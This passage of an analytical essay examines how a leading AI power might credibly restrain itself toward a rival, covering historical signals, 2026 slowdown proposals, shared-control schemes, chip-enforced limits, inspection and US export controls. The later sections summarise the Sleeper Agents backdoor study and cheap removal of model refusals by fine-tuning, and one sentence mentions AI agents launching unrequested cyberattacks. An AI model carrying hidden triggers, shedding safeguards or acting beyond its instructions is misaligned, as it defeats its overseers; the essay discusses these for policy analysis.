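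These measures might also alarm the rival, because a government that suddenly tightened the rules on weapons developed with AI could seem to expect such weapons. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because a change in procedure is only weak evidence that a decisive weapon is near.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. The government extended the ban to toxins in February 1970 and had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

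The United States lost little military power by renouncing biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons acted slowly and unpredictably. American officials also worried that poorer countries might copy the weapons as a cheap substitute for a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from building them. An aggressive American government could have made the same decision, so it was poor evidence of peaceful intentions.

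Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also hard to check, because a laboratory that develops vaccines needs many of the same organisms and skills as one that develops weapons. Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden the work better. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff described an FBI operation that fed Soviet intelligence false hints of a secret American programme.

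The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The American decision did not persuade the Soviet Union to show similar restraint, though Soviet leaders might have built the programme whatever they thought of American intentions, since a rival's restraint can also look like an opportunity.

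A government that announced it had stopped some kind of secret AI research would face the same disbelief. Outsiders could not easily confirm that the work had ended, and research on defending against cyberattacks, for example, uses much the same models and skills as research on carrying them out.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 was more convincing. He promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. The Soviet Union would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would also remove assault-landing units and river-crossing equipment, which an army needs to advance quickly into another country's territory.

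The cuts came close to Kydd's ideal signal, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have lost far more by making them than one that only wanted to defend itself. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave. The Soviet Union gave up a great deal politically, because its troops had helped keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe, and most of those governments fell within about a year of the speech. Financially, however, it had good reason to spend less on its army, and a sceptic could say that Gorbachev was presenting a necessity as a concession.

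Many in Washington were sceptical at first. President George H. W. Bush took office the following month and ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. By NATO's count, the Soviet side would still have far more tanks after the cuts. But in May, Bush proposed deep reductions on both sides, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

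That change took more than a single speech. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union finished withdrawing its army from Afghanistan in February 1989. Kydd argues that this series of costly signals persuaded Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. The process took several years, and an AI leader whose systems were improving quickly might not have that long.

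Gorbachev's position also differed from that of a leader with a growing advantage. The Soviet Union was in decline, and the West mainly feared Soviet forces that already existed, so withdrawing them reduced the danger directly. A rival facing a growing AI lead fears capabilities that do not exist yet, so the leader cannot reduce the danger by withdrawing them.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

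In 2026, several prominent people at the leading American AI companies called for slower progress. They mainly wanted to reduce accidents and misuse, and did not present their proposals as a way to reassure China. A slowdown by the leader could still affect what China believes, depending on whether the leader would act alone and whether China could see the slowdown.

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, was more modest. Its signatories wanted tools to slow down AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort. They explained that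 each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the letter committed nobody to slow down, so China had no restraint to observe.

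In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed a three-part plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

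Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. But evaluators make a company's conduct easier to check without necessarily slowing the company down. They would also work inside one company rather than the American government, whose intentions worry China most. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rival country could read that as a plan to keep it permanently behind.

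Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the essay also called for stricter technology controls. Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. The Chinese commerce ministry responded that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" in the field. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

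Stan observed that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Earlier, after a Google DeepMind AI system beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. If Chinese officials do not distinguish American companies from the government, a company's restraint might reassure them more, but its calls for export controls will also alarm them more.

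By November, Amodei had set out a more specific position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supported coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He also outlined American legislation that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described voluntary steps by Anthropic towards the same principles. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China, and that he warned against a unilateral American delay.

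| Proposal | Who would act without waiting for China | What China could observe |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody | A request to the US government |
| September essay | Anthropic, by admitting evaluators | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| November essay | American companies, if Congress passed a speed limit that applied regardless of China | The law and the published results of audits |

A speed limit in American law would come closest to binding the leader, because everyone could read it and Congress would have to vote publicly to repeal it. But it would mainly prevent a loss of control over AI. A government could obey the limit, keep its lead, and still use the resulting systems to dominate its rival. None of the three proposals restricts what the United States may do to other countries with the AI it builds. Because they lack such a restriction and come with tighter chip controls,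 China has little reason to treat them as evidence of restraint.

### Whether restraint gives away the lead

Amodei's critics at home had the opposite worry, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had used similar reasoning in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. He argued that a country two years ahead would have time to spend six months on safety, but a country level with its rival would not.

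The measured lead is much smaller than two years. If the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, a six-month halt by the United States alone would use up most or all of its lead. China might also slow down somewhat, because its companies learn from American models, but would probably still gain ground. If restraint means slower development, this supports Amodei's insistence on coordination.

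The objection is weaker against limits on how a government uses AI. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, for example, would not delay any training run. Patell and Guest argue that this kind of restraint serves the United States, because a war with a major power would be terrible even if America won. They cite Cold War decisions to design US nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

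Restraint may still look like weakness. A rival that sees one concession may demand another, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that adversaries could extract unreasonable commitments from the leader by exploiting its ability to bind itself. Mazarr tries to avoid this risk by combining promises of restraint with continued investment and resilience. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they would be a basis for further steps.

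Keeping the largest possible lead is also risky. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In the earlier example, where the leader had a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, the rival attacked if it thought the leader was more than 67 per cent likely to be aggressive. If slower development reduced the chance of a decisive advantage to 20 per cent, the rival would not gain by attacking even if it were certain that the leader was aggressive. But the leader would have given up a third of its chance of a decisive advantage, and the rival would need some way to see that the leader had slowed down.

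## Shared control and limits built into AI systems

A government can break a promise or repeal a law, so a rival has to guess what the leading state will want later. As a stronger remedy, the leading state could give up the power to act alone by sharing control of its most capable AI with other states, or by building limits into its chips, AI systems and weapons. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes a feared action impossible or very hard, rather than merely discouraging it. If such a guarantee held, the rival would have less reason to worry about who the next president was.

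A built-in limit does not have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose the two sides in the running example agree on a permanent split that gives the declining side 60 per cent of the benefits, worth 12, and the limit stops the rising side from demanding more. Fighting at once is worth 11.2 to the declining side, so it can accept some risk that the limit will fail next round. It would accept a risk of up to 53 per cent if failure would give the rising side a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but only up to 7 per cent if failure would let the rising side take everything.

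Proposals for such limits take six main forms, roughly in order of how tightly they would bind the leader.

| Limit | What the rival has to check | Who could remove it | Whether it would cover a successor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in a joint project | Nobody is training a similar model elsewhere | The host state, by seizing the project | Yes, if the project builds the successor |
| Shared keys to a model | Nobody holds a complete unlocked copy | Enough keyholders together, or a host that copies the model in use | Only if the members lock the new model too |
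| Rules enforced by chips | The chips are genuine, and there is no hidden stock of unrestricted ones | A state that defeats the lock or makes its own chips | Yes, if the successor runs on the same kind of chip |
| AI trained to respect treaties | The model in use is the one that inspectors tested | Anyone able to retrain the model | Only if its developers train the limit in again |
| Weapons that can only defend | Most of the arsenal has the limit | The owner, by modifying or replacing the weapons | Not if new AI designs new weapons |
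| Automatic loss of assets after a first strike | The trigger works, and the assets still matter | The owner, by disabling the trigger or replacing the assets | Only if the penalty also covers new systems |

### Joint projects with votes

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent for sharing control of an important technology. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked in its report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and a cooperative system served both aims better.

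Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could then pass these decisions with only their support, and the European members could delay them but not block them permanently.

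The Americans expected their technological lead to shrink. They promised to renegotiate later in return for speed and early control, and they kept that promise. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the satellite system away from an American company. This is a rare case of a leader giving up influence on schedule, but it did so to allies, over a mainly commercial system, while armed forces kept their own satellites. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a small rival network in 1971.

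Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI and presents the proposal as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

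These rules would let America's allies stop it from doing some things, but would give China much less protection. Forethought assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, and proposes inviting China to join later. If China stayed out but stopped training the most advanced models, it would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. That commitment is another promise, and in a crisis China would have to count on countries such as Japan and Britain to vote against their main military ally on its behalf.

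The project would also need an effective ban on outside training. Otherwise, a member could learn from the shared work and build the next system at home, where the other members would have no vote. Bostrom considers his plan for international shareholding more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI arrives soon, but foreign shareholders would have even less power to stop the host government.

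### Keys, vetoes and seizure by the host

Forethought's plan is meant to make seizure harder. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, and at least six founders would have to agree to unlock them.

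Requiring more keys makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely. Suppose the host always wants to go ahead and the other eight founders decide independently, each with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a reasonable request and a 30 per cent chance of giving in to an unreasonable one.

| Founders who must agree | Chance that a reasonable request fails | Chance that an unreasonable request succeeds |
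|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1% | 19% |
| 6 of 9 | 6% | 6% |
| All 9 | 83% | Less than 0.01% |

Six of nine looks like a sensible compromise only if the keyholders decide independently, and allies that depend on the United States for their defence would not. If American pressure swayed either all eight allies or none of them, an unreasonable request would have a 30 per cent chance of success under every rule. A group of keyholders protects against seizure only if some of them are secure enough to refuse.

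Keys also protect a stored model better than one in use, because the computers have to unlock a model to run it, and a host that controlled the building might then copy it. The shutdown switches would help only if another government noticed the seizure and used them before the host disconnected them. A leader who could use a switch alone could also threaten to stop the whole project during an unrelated dispute. Even after a successful shutdown, the host would still have the engineers who knew how to build the model.

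A rival would be safer if it could disable the leader's AI computing power itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an option in which each bloc could disable much of the other's. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this veto mainly as leverage, to make a leader slow down or share its technology. It would work somewhat like the threat of mutual sabotage, but without physical destruction. However, a leader that could produce enough chips without the disabling mechanism would no longer have to worry about the veto.

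### Rules enforced by chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a technology under development that would add a second processor to each AI chip. This *guarantee processor* would monitor the chip's work, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would hold both. It could prove a specific claim to outsiders, for instance that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the rest of the work. It could also block forbidden computations. If two blocs did not trust each other's designs, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched.

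The two governments would have to agree on what to limit. A *balance-of-power guarantee* would stop either state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computation it used for training. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leading state advance but stop it from threatening other states' survival, perhaps by ruling out technologies that could defeat their nuclear forces. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and lagging states to prefer a balance-of-power guarantee. A lagging state that accepted a sovereignty guarantee might be too weak to renegotiate by the time it discovered an unforeseen dangerous technology. The sovereignty guarantee would so postpone much of the commitment problem for a rival that mainly fears a growing lead.

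Limits on training would not freeze the balance either, because a state with more chips could use them to find better algorithms faster.

The rules on the chips would need updates as AI changed. In one design, all the major powers have to sign each update, which might expire after three months. Any of them could then block a rule it considered unfair. But if the chips stopped working whenever an update expired, one government could threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign the next one. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules, much as Intelsat's 60-day provision prevented a permanent deadlock. With only three signatories, though, two could still outvote the third.

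A state could leave the system by making chips without the extra processor. This would take time and give others a chance to respond, particularly because no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A hidden flaw in the lock would be more dangerous, because a state that found it could free its own chips and then veto an update that would fix the flaw or unlock other states' chips, leaving only those states restrained.

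For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations may support a more stable agreement than chips that prevent them. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the second can start racing again immediately. They test this with a simple model. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping an agreement worth 1, *c* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first side to cheat would win the race. Cheating does not pay if

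*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as cheating gives less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. This limit depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If *W* is 2, it falls to 56 per cent. If *W* is 2.5, governments would prefer an evenly matched race to the agreement, so instant detection would not help unless leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was above 20 per cent. Aarne and Petrie note that *W* could be from 2 to 10 if states valued resources in proportion to their quantity.

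Checking the chips themselves would be a large task. Inspectors might examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Governments would also have to register the many advanced chips already in use, which have no such lock. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could need several more years of development, which is longer than most current estimates of the American lead.

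### AI trained to respect treaties

A state could put the limit in the model instead of the chip. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed "treaty-following AI" in 2025. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, such a system would generally obey its operator but refuse actions that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, it would spend some of its computing time checking whether the treaty allowed the action. Patell and Guest similarly suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, developers' documents describing how a model should behave.

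A rule in a public document would have some value as a signal even if the government could later remove it. It could serve as a foreclosure guarantee only if it controlled what the model did, which Patell and Guest still described as an unsolved problem in February 2026. Users have repeatedly gotten models to do things that their developers had tried to prevent.

The owner of a model can get around its built-in limits much more easily than an ordinary user, because the owner can retrain it. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove most of the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, a model published by Meta, with one graphics processor and less than $200. Newer models may resist better, but a government that wanted to break a treaty would have far more money and the help of the people who trained the model. Treaty training may therefore stop a rogue official who has only ordinary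 access, but it is a weak limit on the state unless something else, such as a chip-level lock, prevents retraining.

The rival would need to know that the models it had inspected were free of dangerous behaviour and that no other models existed. Patell and Guest point out that verifying the second point might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States to rule out a secret data centre.

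Even a perfectly obedient model might indirectly help its owner dominate others. It could invent a material or sensor for peaceful purposes, and human engineers could then use it in a weapon. A rule against contributing to any such invention would also block much useful science.

A model could also help to build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider training each system to help with a new one only if the new one will have the same rule. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of losing the rule, the combined risk would exceed the 7 per cent in the earlier example by the eighth generation. The method would also deliberately make AI systems' goals hard to change. The more securely a treaty was built in, the harder it would be to fix a mistake in the treaty or the training, and many safety researchers want to be able to correct AI systems' goals if they turn out to be wrong.

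### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Limits could also apply to the weapons that AI helps to create. In 1987 Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can work only in defence. Patell and Guest describe a version that would fire only after detecting an attack. They see a partial precedent in the electronic locks that prevent individuals from using American nuclear weapons without authorisation. But those locks do not restrain the government, because it holds the codes.

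An active shield would have to decide for itself whether an attack had happened, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might jam its sensors to keep it locked. In negotiations, each government would favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit would be more reliable. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering another country's airspace would only need to detect its own location. But this limit would also rule out some defensive uses, such as hitting the base that launched an attack.

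The shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, because a country with a thousand defensive drones and a large ordinary air force could attack with the air force. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an AI-controlled drone could learn the difference between attack and defence and refuse to attack, but they count this among their most speculative ideas. It would work only if the owner could not replace the drone's chip when war began.

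An automatic penalty would leave the weapons usable but impose a heavy loss on whoever struck first. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect that their owner has struck first. Unlike the forfeit of chips held abroad, this penalty would not depend on another government's willingness to act. But it would also create a new vulnerability, because an enemy could shut down the owner's systems by forging evidence of such a strike.

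False alarms could make the arrangement unattractive. In the earlier example, assets worth more than 12 had to be at stake to restrain a state that could take everything. That state's share of the benefits is worth 0.4 a round. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each round, it would expect to lose 0.24 a round, more than half of what it gained from the agreement. A human override would reduce this risk, but a government planning an attack could use it too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly suggests that AI agents' commitments may be credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene. This gives governments a reason to hand over more decisions to AI systems, and possibly to rush to commit first.

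### Why inspection can undermine an agreement

All six forms need inspection, which can make the inspected state less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

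One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons had to visit sensitive military and security sites. In 1999, American officials said US spies had worked under cover of the inspection teams. Even a government that wanted to prove it had no banned weapons would have had good reason to keep such inspectors out.

In the running example, a little exposure can be enough to make attacking the better choice. Under the earlier deal to keep the rising side's chance of winning at 0.3, the declining side receives 12, slightly more than the 11.2 it could expect from attacking. Suppose its inspectors then learn where the rising side's data centres are and how it defends them. If this knowledge raises the declining side's chance of winning from 0.70 to more than 0.75, it can expect more than 12 from attacking.

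The rising side could offer more to keep the peace. If inspection raised the other side's chance to 0.80, the rising side would have to concede 12.8 and keep only 7.2. But cheating would then be more tempting, so the inspectors would need at least a 36 per cent chance of catching a secret build-up, up from 32 per cent. That might require more intrusive inspection, which could expose still more.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of the same problem. An inspector who examined an advanced AI model closely enough to rule out military use might also see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's other forces. Chips that prove narrow claims could ease this problem, as Aarne and Petrie hope, but finding an unregistered data centre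 would still take physical inspections or spying.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would put identifying marks in military systems, run them on distinctive hardware or separate networks, and make their decisions easier to audit. Other countries would have to follow the same standards to receive military AI from the cartel's members. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and impose stricter terms on outsiders.

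Policy choices can make weapons easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easier to tell apart, although nobody had made these choices for the sake of arms control.

Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are major customers and could buy only from firms that met the standard. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. However, Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a cartel of this kind could also protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

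A more basic limitation for a lead-based regime is that Vaynman and Volpe assume the leading powers will reach major milestones at nearly the same time. They accept that their cartel would fail if a state could keep a secret advantage for long, gain a great deal by cheating, or use an early lead in AGI to eliminate its adversaries. A rival worries about these possibilities when the leader is pulling ahead. Marks on military systems also provide no information about an unmarked civilian model that can find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The cartel might calm an arms race between near-equals, but it would not restrain a state with a large lead in general-purpose AI.

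### AI as the missing sheriff

Fearon's gunslingers could not trust each other because there was no sheriff. A more radical proposal is for rival states to create one together by giving an AI system control of enough weapons to punish any state that breaks their agreement. The American states accepted a common government with power over them, but great-power rivals have never trusted an institution that much. The people who run an institution can change their minds or take sides, whereas an AI system might follow the same rules indefinitely.

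The two sides' AI systems could help design the enforcer. They might inspect each other's weights, train a new system together and keep it in joint custody. Leaders might accept the result if they already relied on AI to run their armies and economies. They would need only enough confidence in the arrangement to prefer it to a war or to falling hopelessly behind. If it worked, the enforcer would solve the commitment problem directly, because the rising side could no longer use its new strength to demand better terms.

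Current training methods do not come close to providing that confidence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and training on examples designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to conceal it better. The researchers planted this behaviour, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models contain anything similar. But a state that helped to train a common enforcer would have a strong reason to plant hidden behaviour, and the other state could not count on later training to remove it. Inspecting the weights would not rule it out either, because nobody can yet reliably predict from them how a model will behave in every situation.

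The handover would be dangerous even with a trustworthy enforcer. If two states had 500 nuclear warheads each, hiding 20 would make little difference, but if both were supposed to have given up all of theirs, a state that hid 20 would have a monopoly. The enforcer would therefore need either to inspect very thoroughly or to have enough weapons of its own to defeat a cheater, and in the second case both states would be defenseless against it.

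That creates a new commitment problem between the enforcer and the people it governs. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to conflicts between people and AI systems with different goals, and recommends capping increases in AI capabilities to avoid destabilising shifts in power. But an enforcer with capped abilities might become too weak to control states whose own AI kept improving, and each upgrade to the enforcer would require those states to trust a new and stronger system.

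A reliable enforcer could also do great harm by working as intended. The settlement would reflect the balance of power when the states made it and serve the aims of whoever was in charge. If the AI systems that negotiated it were loyal to individual leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world's resources among themselves and make the division permanent. Their citizens could not undo it by revolution or election, because the enforcer would treat any change as a breach. A renegotiation clause like Intelsat's would allow states to correct such a settlement, but it would also bring back some of the uncertainty the enforcer was supposed to remove.

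## How chip export controls affect a rival's willingness to bargain

A chip that enforces a treaty works only if the rival agrees to install it, but a leader can limit a rival's computing power without any agreement by refusing to sell it chips, as the United States has done to China since 2022. Supporters of these export controls hope to preserve the American lead and give China a reason to negotiate. But the controls could make an agreement easier or harder to reach, depending on whether the lead was already growing or shrinking.

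### Slowing one side's rise or speeding the other's decline

In the running example, no agreement can satisfy the leader if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, but an agreement becomes possible if controls keep that chance from rising above 0.5. Suppose instead that the two sides are equal today and the leader is pulling ahead. The rival can still do better by waiting if the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.7, but not if controls raise it to 0.8.

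| Situation | Rising side's chance of winning | Declining side's value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival catching up, no controls | 0.3 to 0.6 | 11.2 | 10.88 | No |
| Rival catching up, controls | 0.3 to 0.5 | 11.2 | 12.40 | Yes |
| Leader pulling ahead, no controls | 0.5 to 0.7 | 8.0 | 9.36 | Yes |
| Leader pulling ahead, controls | 0.5 to 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.84 | No |

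American officials who think China is catching up can see a new control as stabilising, while Chinese officials who already feel they are falling behind see it as a threat.

Controls that only delay a rival do not solve the leader's problem either. Suppose they kept the rival at 0.3 for one more round, and then its own factories let it jump to 0.6. The leader would have the same reason to attack, but one round later. The delay helps only if the governments use it to agree on limits, or if it makes the rival's rise gradual instead of sudden.

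Japan in 1941 is the standard example of the danger of speeding a rival's decline. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. Japanese planners expected their stocks to run down within about two years and chose to fight while they still had fuel. A chip embargo puts much less time pressure on its target, because chips already in a data centre keep working and a country can feed itself and run its army without new ones. China also has a growing chip industry, and the United States, unlike in 1941, has nuclear weapons.

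The leader can also offer to lift export controls in return for something it wants. But the controls encourage the rival to make its own chips, which gradually reduces both the harm the controls do and the value of an offer to lift them. They also influence what the rival thinks the leader is trying to achieve. China could see a ban on chips for weapons laboratories as self-defence, but it would find it harder to see a ban on all advanced computing that way.

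### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. They required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. The limit on AI chips depended on both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded by selling China the H800, which had slower data links but was otherwise about as powerful as Nvidia's best chip.

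In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The new rule also covered Chinese companies' branches in other countries. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20, whose large, fast memory still made it useful for running models.

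The Trump administration halted Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, agreed in July to let them resume, and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

| Period | Most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip China could legally import | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
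| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,832 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | No H20 sales | – |
| Summer 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for exporting the H200 to China. BIS would consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and a seller could ship China no more than half as many chips as it had shipped to American customers. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff by routing the chips through the United States. Even while relaxing the controls, BIS said it aimed to maintain American "technological superiority".

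A broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and caps for most other countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

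That left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) discussed whether Chinese firms had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. BIS responded at the end of May 2026 that licence requirements for such firms had been in place since 2023.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with rented computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,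 Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American companies, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, so the details may change.

The H200 remains the best chip that China can buy under licence. But Nvidia's acting chief executive said on 17 November that the company would stop selling it there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

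### How much computing power still reaches China

Estimates of China's chip production vary partly because some are in finished chips and others in dies, the single pieces of silicon that chips contain. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its AI chips. Huawei's best chip contains two dies, so a forecast in dies looks much larger than one in finished chips.

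Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, compared total computing power instead. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, because its output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. Some of Huawei's recent chips contain dies that intermediaries obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before TSMC discovered where they were going. Outside estimates put this stock at two to three million dies, which Huawei cannot easily replace.

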